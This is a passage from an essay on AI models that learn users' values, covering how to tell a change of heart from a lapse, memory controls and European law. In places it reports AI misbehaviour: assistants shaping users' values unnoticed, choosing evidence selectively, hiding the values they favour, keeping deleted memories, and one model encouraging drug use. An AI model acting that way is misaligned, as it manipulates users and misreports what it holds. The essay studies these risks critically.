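A record of Alex's earlier views could show her that she now thinks differently, but not why. She may have reconsidered, or she may be tired and looking for an excuse. An assistant that advises her from a profile has to judge which, because its next advice depends on it.

Lang returns to the guest, here called Ines, whose host offers her meat. According to her profile, she wants to be a vegetarian, but when the assistant reminds her of that ideal, she replies that it isn't hers. The assistant could "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever she now says she values, or "drop anchor" by keeping to the values she started with. This choice is central to Lang's Anchoring Problem.

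### Three explanations for one complaint

Ines's reply has three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

| Explanation | What she might say | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The profile was wrong | "I never thought that" | Correct the entry |
| She has changed | "I no longer think that" | Update the entry |
| She is rationalising a lapse | Either of these | Keep the entry and help her with whatever is making it hard to live by |

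Lang expects the first two to be fairly easy to tell apart if Ines is truthful and knows herself well. The third is difficult because someone making excuses uses the same words, and may believe them.

Ines may also accept the ideal but reject the pace. Lang mentions a person who wants to lose 20 pounds, but not within a month and by any means necessary. Ines may want to give up meat, but not start at a stranger's table. Lang treats this as a gap in the profile, which should include how she wants to reach her ideal.

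### Why no fixed policy works

If an assistant always followed Ines's latest statement, her profile would list her as vegetarian on Monday but not on Friday. She may have started using it because she knows how easily she talks herself out of things, and it would fail her when she most wanted help.

An assistant that always held to her earlier values would be no better. It would keep a misread remark in her profile permanently and mistake a real change for weakness. People revise their wills, leave marriages and lose their faith, and others generally accept that these changes can be authentic.

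Lang borrows a case to show how alike a change of heart and a lapse can look. A man believes in utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. His adviser tells him to give far more to charity, and he decides that the theory demands too much. He may have discovered that he never fully believed it, or found a good objection to it. But he could say exactly the same thing if he still believed it and had turned "I find this too hard" into "this is too much to ask".

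### Which weakness, and which conflict

Akrasia is the clearest kind of lapse. Ines thinks she should leave the stew, and she eats it anyway. Socrates denied that this was possible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* quotes his claim in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody who believes a better course is possible will continue on a worse one. An assistant built on that view would conclude that Ines had changed her mind every time she ate the stew.

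*What in the world is weakness of will?* distinguishes akrasia from another weakness, revising a resolution too readily. By dessert, Ines may have decided that giving up meat was a silly idea. Her judgement would then match her conduct, so asking whether she thinks meat is wrong would reveal no conflict. The assistant would need to ask when she changed her mind and whether she had doubts before the stew arrived.

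Callard explained her view of akrasia in an interview with Richard Marshall. Suppose Ines weighs the taste of the stew against her concern for animals, decides that taste matters less, and eats the stew anyway. Callard thinks taste can't be her reason for eating it, because she would be counting it twice. The reason must come from a point of view that her deliberation left out, often a childlike one that wants pleasure now. Callard calls a clash between two such points of view an intrinsic conflict. An extrinsic conflict is a choice between things that one person can happily value together, such as a hike and a concert.

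Dinner with a host could involve either kind of conflict. If Ines eats the stew because refusing would hurt someone who has been generous to her, kindness to the host conflicts with concern for animals. This conflict is extrinsic because she can care about both. She may have chosen badly, but on Lang's account she has not been akratic, and the assistant should help her weigh her reasons. If she eats it because it smells wonderful, a lapse is more likely. The assistant could ask which dish she would have taken if the host had also cooked lentils.

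For intrinsic conflicts, Lang recommends supporting, by default, the point of view Ines endorses on reflection. She has usually held it longer and hopes to live up to it. The default has to remain open to challenge, because a new value may start as one she does not yet endorse.

An assistant therefore needs its own theory of how values change, and Lang argues that users must not be able to personalise it. If the assistant used Ines's views about changing values as its rules, it would have to judge any change in those views by the old rules. By approving the change, it would discard the rules that justified its approval.

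### Huckleberry Finn

A lapse is sometimes better than the judgement it goes against. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. Having grown up among slaveholders, Huck believes he is wronging Jim's owner. He sets out to turn Jim in, but lies to the slave hunters instead and feels guilty about it. Philosophers call doing the right thing against one's own judgement inverse akrasia. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) uses the story to explore how sympathy can conflict with a "bad morality", Bennett's term for a morality whose principles he deeply disapproves of.

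Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed one's integrity is evidence of akrasia, or weakness of will, whereas feeling estranged from an old ideal is evidence of real change. Huck would look like a clear case of weakness to Lang's adviser, because he feels guilty, still accepts the morality he was taught, and can't give an argument against it. An adviser that supported his considered view might help him find the courage to hand Jim over.

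Lang knows the case and says such evidence can be overturned, but Huck is in no position to overturn it. The adviser would do better to ask what Huck's reluctance is a response to. It is a response to Jim, a man who trusts him, whereas Ines's appetite is a response to a smell. Asking Huck to describe Jim might help him see that his sympathy is a reason and not a failing. But the adviser would need some moral judgement of its own to know that this question was worth asking, and it could not get that judgement from Huck's profile.

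### Co-reasoning as a procedure

For the exchange of reasons that he calls co-reasoning, Lang offers sample questions instead of a script, but they suggest an order:

1. The assistant asks whether Ines ever held the value.
2. It asks what she was thinking and feeling when it gave the advice she rejected.
3. It asks why the old view now seems wrong. If she says it is too demanding, it asks whether other commitments once felt that way and she kept them, and what is different now.
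4. If it doubts her account, it explains why, so that she can answer.
5. It corrects the profile, updates it or leaves it as it is.

The assistant asks for stronger reasons when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained. Ines, for example, has not eaten meat for a year. If she says she has started eating mussels because they probably can't suffer, the change is small and has a clear reason. If she says halfway through a barbecue that animals don't matter, the assistant can reasonably ask for a stronger reason.

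When she can't say why she sees things differently, or the evidence is mixed, Lang's assistant leaves the profile unchanged and waits. It would be fairer to mark the entry as disputed and stop basing advice on it until the question is settled.

Lang gives the assistant no veto over what Ines does. The assistant isn't present in her life and depends heavily on what she tells it, so it has to treat her account as evidence it could not get elsewhere. Ines is also the one who has to live with the result. Lang adds that an adviser that overrode her perspective would no longer be personalised, even if she had asked for one that did.

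But his assistant can refuse to revise the profile until she gives it adequate reasons, which in effect lets it veto the change. She is free to eat what she likes, but she may still get advice meant for a person she says she doesn't want to be. Once she has heard the assistant's doubts, there is a good case for letting her decide what goes in the profile, just as she decides what to eat.

### An illustration

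In an invented exchange, Ines tells her assistant that she never wanted to be a vegetarian and that it should stop raising the subject. It replies that she wrote in March that she wanted to stop eating animals, and asks whether it misunderstood. She explains that she had just watched a film about factory farms and that her objection was to those, but at the time she thought all farms were much the same.

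The assistant asks whether anything has happened since. She says that in June she stayed with a cousin who keeps sheep, and came home thinking that meat from a farm like that was acceptable. She told two vegetarian friends, and one of them was quite cross with her.

It then asks about last Friday, when she wanted a recipe for a supermarket chicken. Ines says she was tired, the chicken was cheap and she felt bad afterwards. It asks whether she would like the profile to treat supermarket chicken as acceptable from now on, and she says no.

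Each of the three explanations is partly right. The entry from March was too broad, her view of small farms changed in June, and Friday was a lapse. The assistant changes her ideal to avoiding factory-farmed meat and offers to find some cheap meals for Fridays. Her conversation with her friends is good evidence that the change in June was real, because the conversation was hard for her and happened well before she wanted the chicken.

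### Advisers that question and advisers that inspire

Lara and Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose an assistant that starts with no list of values from its designers or the user. The user suggests an answer to a moral problem, the assistant questions it, and the user makes the final decision. The assistant might ask what she means by a word, or whether she has noticed that two of her claims conflict. It would also use sensors to detect when she was short of sleep or had not eaten for hours, so it could warn her that this was a bad time to decide.

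Lara and Deckers object to advisers that treat the user's values as a fixed benchmark. They argue that the user gets little practice in moral reasoning and may become more reluctant to question her values once a machine she considers reliable has based its advice on them. Co-reasoning gives Ines practice, since she has to argue her case. It does less to make her question her values, because Lang's assistant mainly asks whether she has changed, not whether she was right before.

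The Socratic assistant could point out to Ines that something can be hard and still be her duty, but without a record of her values, it would not notice that she thought differently in March. Lara and Deckers admit that it also cannot directly give people willpower. They hope that good arguments will gradually change people's feelings, and suggest that virtual reality could make the effects of a choice more vivid. An assistant could combine the two designs, using its memory to notice an apparent change and Socratic questions to test both the old view and the new one.

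In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also favour Socratic designs. They distinguish authority machines, whose advice users take on trust, from inspiration machines, which help users see something for themselves. They argue that people can learn that it is raining either by being told or by having someone point at the window, but gain moral understanding only by working out the reasons themselves. Someone who has merely accepted that stealing from a friend is wrong may not know what to do in an unfamiliar case.

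Advice phrased as a question does not always inspire. As Landes, Voinea and Uszkai point out, asking someone whether she is sure she wants the steak can be a disguised order. A plain statement can also inspire if the user examines it. The assistant therefore needs enough credibility for Ines to consider what it says, but not so much that she accepts it without thinking.

### Whether people respond to the reasons

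Three experiments in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) suggest that this balance is hard to achieve. Participants considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 after finding that it would fetch $300 online. They answered on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read advice written by GPT-4o and attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. Selfish advice produced answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than altruistic advice did. The supposed source made no detectable difference, though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

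In the second, 490 people first asked their own questions of an AI that gave either sensible or useless answers. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless AI recommended interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant. People rated the useless AI far lower, but its later advice on a dilemma changed their answers about as much as the sensible AI's did.

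The third experiment varied the reasons the AI gave for its advice. All 663 participants used the sensible AI, which then recommended the selfish option. It gave plausible reasons, absurd reasons (such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated), or only a restatement of the dilemma. Advice without reasons moved answers 6.9 points towards the recommendation, and advice with absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away. Plausible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons, although participants said the plausible reasons made them rethink more.

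Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI's moral advice unless something in it looks obviously wrong. Kruegel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) similarly found in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* that people were no more likely to follow advice when it came with reasons.

There is fairly strong evidence that people defer, but weaker evidence that good reasons add nothing. The figures from the third experiment imply that plausible reasons moved answers by about 10 points, and a sample of this size could easily miss a true difference of 3 points. The reasons were also rather obvious, since most people can see why an extra $100 would be useful.

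The experiments show that adding an explanation to a recommendation is not enough to make people judge it on its merits. Participants noticed the mention of sentient laptops, but a mistake in a value profile is likely to sound much more reasonable, so it may be harder to notice. Co-reasoning might make Ines think harder because she would have to give reasons of her own, but the experiments did not test this, since participants only had to read the advice.

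### When a mistaken profile comes true

Suppose the assistant tells Ines that her guilt about the chicken shows she still thinks all meat is wrong. She disagrees, but it has read two years of her messages, so she assumes it must have noticed something. She starts refusing her cousin's lamb, and by winter she does think all meat is wrong. The profile is now accurate, and any later check will confirm it. Lang calls this kind of undue influence on a user's values the interference problem.

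He thinks the risk depends on the user and on the assistant's manner. Someone who consults the assistant occasionally, out of curiosity, faces little risk. The risk is greatest for a user who trusts it as Otto trusts his notebook. Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease in a philosophical thought experiment, writes down what he needs to remember and never doubts what he reads in the notebook. Isolated and impressionable people are also at greater risk.

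Lang replies that no way of presenting information is free of influence, and that an adviser with no influence would be useless. Friends and advertisers already affect what people value. A personalised assistant at least starts from the user's own commitments, and the user can choose how strongly it tries to influence her. If the user has no clear preference, Lang thinks the assistant should be cautious by default, for instance by stating facts in plain text and avoiding emotional appeals.

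A cautious default is sensible, but the user's oversight may not protect her much. Most participants in Landes and colleagues' third experiment said the AI had not affected their answers. Lara and Deckers expect people to take more pride in a decision reached through Socratic dialogue because it is their own, and that pride could make the assistant's influence even harder to notice. As a simple precaution, the assistant could ask what she thinks before revealing its own guess. Its guess would then be less likely to shape her answer, and any disagreement would be visible.

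### Articulate users and unwelcome doubts

Asking users for reasons favours people who are good at giving them. A barrister could defend a lapse, while someone who finds it hard to talk about feelings might fail to defend a real change. Lang leaves to future work the design of advisers for people with little self-insight or little capacity for long discussions. The bias is worse if the assistant tends to give way when users argue back, as some models did in the tests described earlier.

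Ines's conduct can help show whether she has changed her mind when her eloquence might mislead the assistant. If she really thinks that eating meat is acceptable, she should stop criticising her brother for it, and she should hold the same view on days when she doesn't want meat. A new principle that appears only when it is convenient deserves some suspicion. This test takes time, and it works only if she tells the assistant about her brother.

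An assistant that doubts what people say about their own minds can also be paternalistic. For example, a woman who leaves a strict religion makes a large change, which may look sudden to an assistant that never heard about her private doubts, and she may feel guilty for years about working on the holy day. On Lang's criteria, she would have to meet a high standard of proof and her guilt would count against her, even though she may already have had this argument with her whole family.

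Lang can reply that she chose to use the assistant, that it can't stop her, and that guilt is only one piece of evidence. A good friend might also ask whether she was sure, but would ask only once or twice and then accept the answer. The assistant should do the same, especially when its continued doubt would harm her more than a mistaken update. If she later returns to her faith, it can change the profile back.

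### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Co-reasoning, as Lang describes it, also requires the assistant to explain faithfully how it reached its doubts. Language models do not reliably do this. Lang acknowledges complaints that their explanations can be made up after the fact and differ sharply from the process that produced the answer. He points to tools from Goodfire AI and Neuronpedia that let people view and alter some of the features inside a model, but someone could know which features were active without knowing why the model doubted Ines.

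The assistant's evidence can still be useful even when its account of its own reasoning is wrong. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai describe a scientist whose colleague always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think again, and she finds a real mistake. Similarly, if the assistant shows Ines what she wrote in March, she can judge for herself what she meant, regardless of why the assistant chose that message.

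The choice of messages can mislead her, however. If the assistant doubted her because its training had biased it towards vegetarianism, it might show her twelve remarks against eating meat and leave out five in favour. Each quotation would be genuine, and she would have no reason to suspect that any were missing. The assistant should therefore also search for evidence that she is right and show it to her before she answers.

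## Letting users inspect, correct and limit what is learned

Ines can argue with a message that her assistant quotes to her, but not with five that it leaves out. To catch the omission she needs access to the record, or help from somebody who has it. A personalised assistant is accountable to its user to the extent that she has four abilities:

- to see her profile and the evidence for each entry
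- to correct it
- to limit what the assistant uses it for
- to call on someone other than the assistant to check it

Users who can see and correct their profiles also need to be able to limit how the assistant uses each entry, because it may apply a true entry where it doesn't belong. If the assistant has changed a user's values, she may find nothing to correct because the profile accurately describes her new values, and she might need someone else to notice the change.

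### A chatbot that kept returning to a divorce

Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* describes how Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot about his wife and three children. When the couple separated, he mentioned it so that the chatbot would leave her out of plans for a trip. The chatbot then kept raising the divorce in unrelated conversations. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested the divorce might be stretching him thin, and when he complained about a frustrating day at work, it blamed the divorce for his stress. He told it to stop, but by his account it "wouldn't let go of it".

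The chatbot had its facts right, and deleting the divorce from its memory could have led it to include his ex-wife in his travel plans. He needed a limit on use, so that the chatbot would consider the divorce when planning trips but not when explaining his moods. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) suggests a control of this kind for AI companions. A user could restrict what she said about a problem at work to conversations about that problem, but still let the companion use her working hours when giving advice about sleep. Before retrieving a memory, the system would check whether it was relevant and whether she had permitted that use.

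The chatbot had also concluded that the divorce explained his stress. If it stored that conclusion separately, deleting the original fact would not remove it. A user who wants to withdraw a fact must therefore be able to find whatever the assistant has inferred from it.

Other errors need different corrections. A parent who asks about a child's ADHD symptoms may later get productivity advice for an attention problem because the chatbot recorded the symptoms as the parent's. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, one participant said that the AI treated her as introverted in every situation, although she was sometimes outgoing. That entry was partly true, but it should have been limited to certain situations. Many entries about values would need similar limits. For example, Nora may think she owes frankness to her friends but not to strangers.

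Del Rosario eventually used separate chatbots for separate parts of his life, and an anonymous mode for sensitive subjects. This works, but he has to maintain the divisions himself. He also loses some of what he likes about memory, such as answers that take into account his children's need for car seats or the full context of a difficult period.

### What current assistants allow

ChatGPT has several memory controls, which vary by plan and region. OpenAI's help page describes what each one does and leaves in place.

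| Control | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references to the information | The original chat, file or email |
| Deleting a chat | Removes the conversation | Any saved memory that ChatGPT made from it |
| Deleting a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT using it for personalisation | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes what the memory summary shows and turns memory off | Past chats |
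| Turning off "Reference chat history" | Schedules information remembered from chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and any saved memories |
| Unpersonalised temporary chat | Neither uses nor creates memories | Existing memories, for use in other chats |

ChatGPT may also list sources under an answer, such as a past chat or email that contributed to it, and the user can mark a source as not relevant. OpenAI acknowledges that neither these lists nor the memory summary is complete. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

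These controls give users a partial view of their profiles and several ways to correct them, but they do less to limit how an assistant uses what it has learned. "Don't mention this again" would spare Del Rosario the remarks about his divorce, but the assistant might still give him gentler advice because of it, and he would find that harder to notice. Some workplace users can confine memory to a single project, which is closer to what he needed. The controls also do little to help other people check an assistant's advice. If a user shares a conversation through a link, ChatGPT leaves out the memory sources, which protects her privacy but prevents a friend reading the conversation from seeing what shaped the advice.

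Other companies offer similar controls. According to Hindustan Times, Google lets users keep personalisation on while blocking specific information from resurfacing, and Microsoft lets them update or delete individual memories or turn memory off. Claude lets users review and delete what it has stored in the memory section of its settings. Many users don't know about these controls or never look at them.

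*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested how well such controls work in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people with details drawn from a list of 83 personal attributes, and had software chat with each assistant as those people. The details were unusual, so an assistant that later gave them correctly must have remembered them. The researchers then questioned the assistants with memory on, and again after deleting everything.

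On average, the memory that users could see contained about 20% less than the assistants actually held. Deletion greatly reduced what the assistants disclosed, but all five still revealed something afterwards, including details about health and self-harm. When pasted text contained phrases such as "remember", storage rose by 25% in Copilot, 15% in Claude and 10% in Gemini, compared with ordinary chat. A user who pastes in a colleague's email could add to her own profile without meaning to.

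The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only two invented people, but the leftover information is a clear failure of control. Leftover information about values would be even harder to detect. Jarin and colleagues could recognise a distinctive detail they had planted, but if Alex deletes "User puts career first" and the assistant keeps favouring her career, she can't easily tell whether the old entry has survived or the assistant gives everyone that advice.

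*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators require memory that users can inspect and edit, and stop companies from putting the controls deep in a settings menu, which would help people who never find them. To close the gap that Jarin and colleagues measured, the requirement would have to cover everything the assistant remembers about a user, not only the notes it displays.

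### Sources, dates and expiry

A profile is easier to challenge if each entry shows where it came from. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory system that records which messages each fact came from, when the fact holds and when the system learned it. It also labels each entry as the user's belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. The system adds new facts without overwriting old ones, and users can inspect, correct, delete and undo memories.

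Such a record would help Ines with the mistaken entry about meat that later came true. The label would show that the idea came from the assistant, and the dates would show that the assistant recorded it before it was true of her. She could still decide that the assistant had been right about her, but she would not mistake its guess for something she had said.

Keeping a full history, however, conflicts with letting users delete what was learned. Someone who leaves a strict religion may want no trace of her old beliefs in a company's files, even if that trace would help her see how she had changed. She should be able to erase the history as well as the current entry, though this will make some later checks impossible.

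Long histories also take time to read. The 65 people with saved memories in Dash and colleagues' study had about 32 each, few enough to check in one sitting. The newer summaries change continually, and hardly anyone will read every revision. A short notice listing only changes to recorded values, sent perhaps once a month, would take less time to read.

Some entries should expire automatically. A participant in *Before Bringing It Up* thought a week was long enough for an AI to remember a passing mood. In another participant's role-play, the story moved on two years and the character's grades improved, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student.

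Values need a different rule, because people often want help keeping to them. If Ines's wish to avoid factory-farmed meat expired after six months, the assistant would stop supporting her just when her resolve might be fading. It could instead pause advice based on the entry and ask an open question about how she now wants to eat. No participant in the companion study argued against the AI asking before it used a memory, but that doesn't mean people want to confirm every use.

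*What should AI forget?* (2026) considers what an assistant should keep out of memory by default. It cites research in which users found AI memory too detailed and often misunderstood what deleting data did, so relying on them to delete it is a poor safeguard. An assistant could store values that users state and discard its guesses about their religion or loyalties. It would then miss some useful patterns, such as the growing gaps between Alex's visits to her parents.

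The strictest proposal is draft legislation for teenagers from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group. According to Hindustan Times, it would require chatbots to wipe their memory between sessions so that they could not build on a teenager's harmful state of mind. This would also prevent them from forming a profile of the teenager's values and giving any help that depends on one.

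### Measuring values before use and again later

A record of revisions can't show what Alex valued before she started using the assistant, so someone has to ask her before she turns memory on. She could answer Schwartz's questionnaire and describe what she would do in a few difficult cases. A year later she would do both again without the assistant's help, and see her earlier answers only after she had finished. If she saw them first, she might just approve them, as most PRISM-X participants did with their own old statements. She or an independent service should hold the answers, because an assistant that had read them could influence her second set.

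A questionnaire can reveal only large changes in one person's values. Suppose that Alex's answer to a single item varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.9 points (an invented figure), even when her values stay the same. The score for each value averages three items, so its standard deviation is 0.9/√3, or about 0.52. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.73. A change would have to exceed 1.96 × 0.73, or about 1.4 points on a six-point scale, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

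Rahman and colleagues found shifts of 0.3 to 0.5 points on a broader measure after a single conversation, so a change of that size in one of Alex's values would go unnoticed. If she answered on four separate days at the start and four at the end, the threshold would fall to about 0.7 points. With 19 values to compare, about one would cross the threshold by chance, so a large difference is a reason to talk to her about that value but doesn't prove that it has changed.

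Even a real change in her priorities would not show that the assistant caused it, since her father may have fallen ill in the meantime. But the revision record could help narrow down the explanations. If her priorities changed before the assistant began recommending evening courses, those recommendations are unlikely to be the cause.

### Who sets the bounds

These proposals leave open how far users may go in shaping an assistant. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes three tiers of limits, none of which may permit what a higher tier forbids. The law sets the outer limits, so nobody may personalise a model to incite genocide or produce child abuse material. Each company then sets its own limits within the law. One might let users have a model with far-right or far-left values, and another might allow only centrist positions.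 Users decide the rest, such as the style of answers and what the model remembers.

This follows the principle of proportionality, that the strictness of a limit should match the risk. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers would place the limits differently. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, users could shape an assistant however they liked as long as they did not harm others. Communitarian thinkers would also ask whether personalisation served the common good.

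The scheme deals fairly well with what users do to others through an assistant. Lang's aspiring eugenicist would run up against a company's rules first, and then the law if he incited violence. The scheme does less for Alex, because advice to take an evening course breaks no rule in any tier. Kirk and colleagues list dependency, the reinforcement of biases, and profiling that weakens people's ability to define their own identity as risks to users themselves. They do not claim that users would, on reflection, endorse the results of personalisation.

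Kirk and colleagues' tiers leave companies to manage most of these risks. They note that profit is one motive behind companies' rules, and that providers could exploit dependency much as social media firms profit from time spent on their platforms. Alex might want to set her own bound, such as requiring the assistant to tell her whenever its advice has favoured work for a month. She can do so only if the company builds that control and makes it reliable.

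### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The latest version, announced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five core values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

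The Spec's guidance on steering users resembles Queloz's worry about predicting what a person must decide. A passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* allows the model to help a user reflect, for example before she sends an angry email she may regret. But the model must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

Several of the Spec's examples concern memory. When a user compares job offers, the model may apply priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets her correct them (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system, by contrast, hid the values it was favouring. In another example, a user who has said he is a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision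 unless he explicitly asks for a partisan view (Clubic, *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*).

The guidance, as thezvi summarises it, is that the model should work remembered information into its answers silently or naturally where possible. This is sensible for a fact like the user's home town, but a remembered value can determine which job the model recommends, so the model should state that value even if the answer reads less smoothly.

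The Spec also covers users who want protection from their own impulses. If someone has asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on a whim and then asks for a lava cake, the model should check with him first and place the order if he confirms. thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. That seems right for cake, but binding someone's values that firmly could hold Ines to an ideal she had good reason to give up. A single question at least makes her notice that she is departing from it.

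Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), personalisation based on cues such as a user's history can override only "guidelines", the weakest of five levels of authority. The same version commits OpenAI not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. According to thezvi, the 2026 update left these commitments unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a top-level section, added in October 2025, that discourages language or behaviour that could lead to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness, but a user with plenty of friends could still leave all her moral judgements to ChatGPT.

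In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic mostly favours cultivating good values and judgement over strict rules, although it acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but a person trying to improve their own skills needs a different kind of help. If a user depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the user having other support too.

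Under the constitution, Claude may influence people through legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, but should treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable disclosing the influence. Claude should also encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views. An assistant that hid Alex's free Sundays would fail the disclosure test. But Claude can apply that test only to influence it recognises, and it might not recognise a tendency to favour success that it had picked up in training.

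Both documents are public, so outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with them. According to Infobae, OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Each company can also rewrite its rules, as OpenAI did several times between September 2025 and October 2026.

### Legal limits in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The main ban, in Article 5, covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the techniques must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead the person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban, with the same harm requirement,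 covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

An assistant that learned to encourage drug use in vulnerable people, as Williams and colleagues' model did, might meet these conditions, but Alex's case probably would not. Hiding her free Sundays could count as deceptive, and under the Act's preamble harm can accumulate over time. However, a court would look for something like damage to her health or finances, and a change in her values alone is not that kind of harm. She would also have to show what she would have decided without the assistant. Under the preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative.

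Data protection law matches the first three abilities more closely. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for a copy of their personal data, which is how Dash and colleagues' participants got their chat histories. They can also have inaccurate data corrected, have data erased in some circumstances and object to some uses, including all direct marketing.

These rights extend to much of what a company infers. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments. By that reasoning, "User puts career first" is Alex's personal data even though she never said it. Data that reveals religious or philosophical beliefs has extra protection. In 2022 the court applied that kind of protection to data that reveals sensitive facts only indirectly, so a detailed value profile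 could easily qualify.

It is less clear how someone would prove that an inferred value is inaccurate. A company could answer that the entry correctly records its model's estimate. Alex could then fairly ask the company to add her disagreement and stop relying on the estimate. The right to move data to another service is narrower, because it covers data a person has provided and not what a company has inferred from that data. Alex might take her chats to a new assistant but not the profile the old one built.

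Enforcement also depends on how the company stores the information. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which the UK's data protection regulator warns that correcting or erasing data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. This problem arises when training has encoded the data in the model's parameters. A written profile avoids it, which is another reason to prefer one to per-user training for anything as personal as values.

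### Loyalty, advertising and the sale of user data

Such rights rely on the user to discover a problem and complain. Some legal scholars would place a duty on the company instead. Jack Balkin, in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), compares companies that hold intimate information with doctors and lawyers, who may not use clients' information against them. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog go further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

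A duty of loyalty could protect users from advertising that exploits accurate profiles. OpenAI's 2025 Spec forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company. In one of its examples, a user with little money asks about a paid plan, and the model tells him that the free one may be enough. This rule governs the model's goals but doesn't determine what a company may do with a profile. Jarin and colleagues list targeted advertising among the possible uses of stored memories, with ChatGPT as their example. If Alex's profile records that she feels guilty about her parents, an advertiser could show her expensive gifts on the evenings she works late. This would rely on the profile being accurate, so her right to correct errors would not protect her.

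A profile can also outlast the company that made it. For example, a company that runs AI companions could go bankrupt and sell the service to another company, along with its users' conversations. Jarin and colleagues include sales to third parties among the possible uses of stored memories.

If a company that makes AI companions were sold, people who had confided in a companion would be dealing with a company they had not chosen. Even if the buyer kept every promise in the privacy policy, it could retrain the companions to pursue different goals, using everything users had told them before the sale. A duty of loyalty would need to bind the buyer as well, or require fresh consent before the data was transferred.

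In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen criticise Balkin's proposal. They argue that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company whose profits depend on holding people's attention can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. Lawmakers could put the duty to users first, but some companies would then have to give up their main source of income.

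If an assistant learns Alex's values, a company required to serve her "best interests" would also have to choose between her present and future values, because her interests look different depending on which ones count. A narrower duty would spare the company from deciding what she ought to value. It would forbid the company to profit from influencing her values, for example by selling advertisers access to her profile or training the assistant to bring her back each week.

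### When the user approves of the change

The main objection to all these controls is that they rely on the user's judgement, which the assistant may already have altered. Suppose Alex opens her profile after two years and reads that she puts her career first. She agrees, so she corrects nothing and sees no reason to limit how the assistant uses the profile.

Her answers from before she used the assistant can at least show her that she once thought otherwise. The revision record might also show that the assistant suggested extra work 30 times in a year and a visit to her parents twice. If she still approves, she is approving of how she changed as well as the result. This reply has limits, because in the experiment by Williams-Ceci and others, telling people about an assistant's bias did not stop it from shifting their attitudes.

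She can also compare the assistant's advice with advice that ignores her profile. For example, she could ask ChatGPT the same question about a promotion with memory on and in an unpersonalised temporary chat, several times each because answers vary. If only the personalised answers favour the promotion, her profile is probably the reason. She can't learn from this how she came to have the values in her profile, but she can do it without an expert or an earlier measurement.

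Someone who knew Alex before may notice changes that she can't. Her sister might remember that Alex used to turn down weekend work without hesitation. But her sister may also want more help with their parents, so she isn't neutral, and Alex may not want her to read the profile. A counsellor with no stake in the answer could go through the old and new answers with Alex instead. Either person should ask questions and leave the decision to Alex, because letting her old values automatically prevail would be another form of lock-in.

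Alex could make arrangements before any change happens, such as planning a month each year with the assistant's memory turned off and asking herself at the end whether her priorities look the same. A shift that depends on daily encouragement may fade in that time, though it may not if she has already moved cities for the job.

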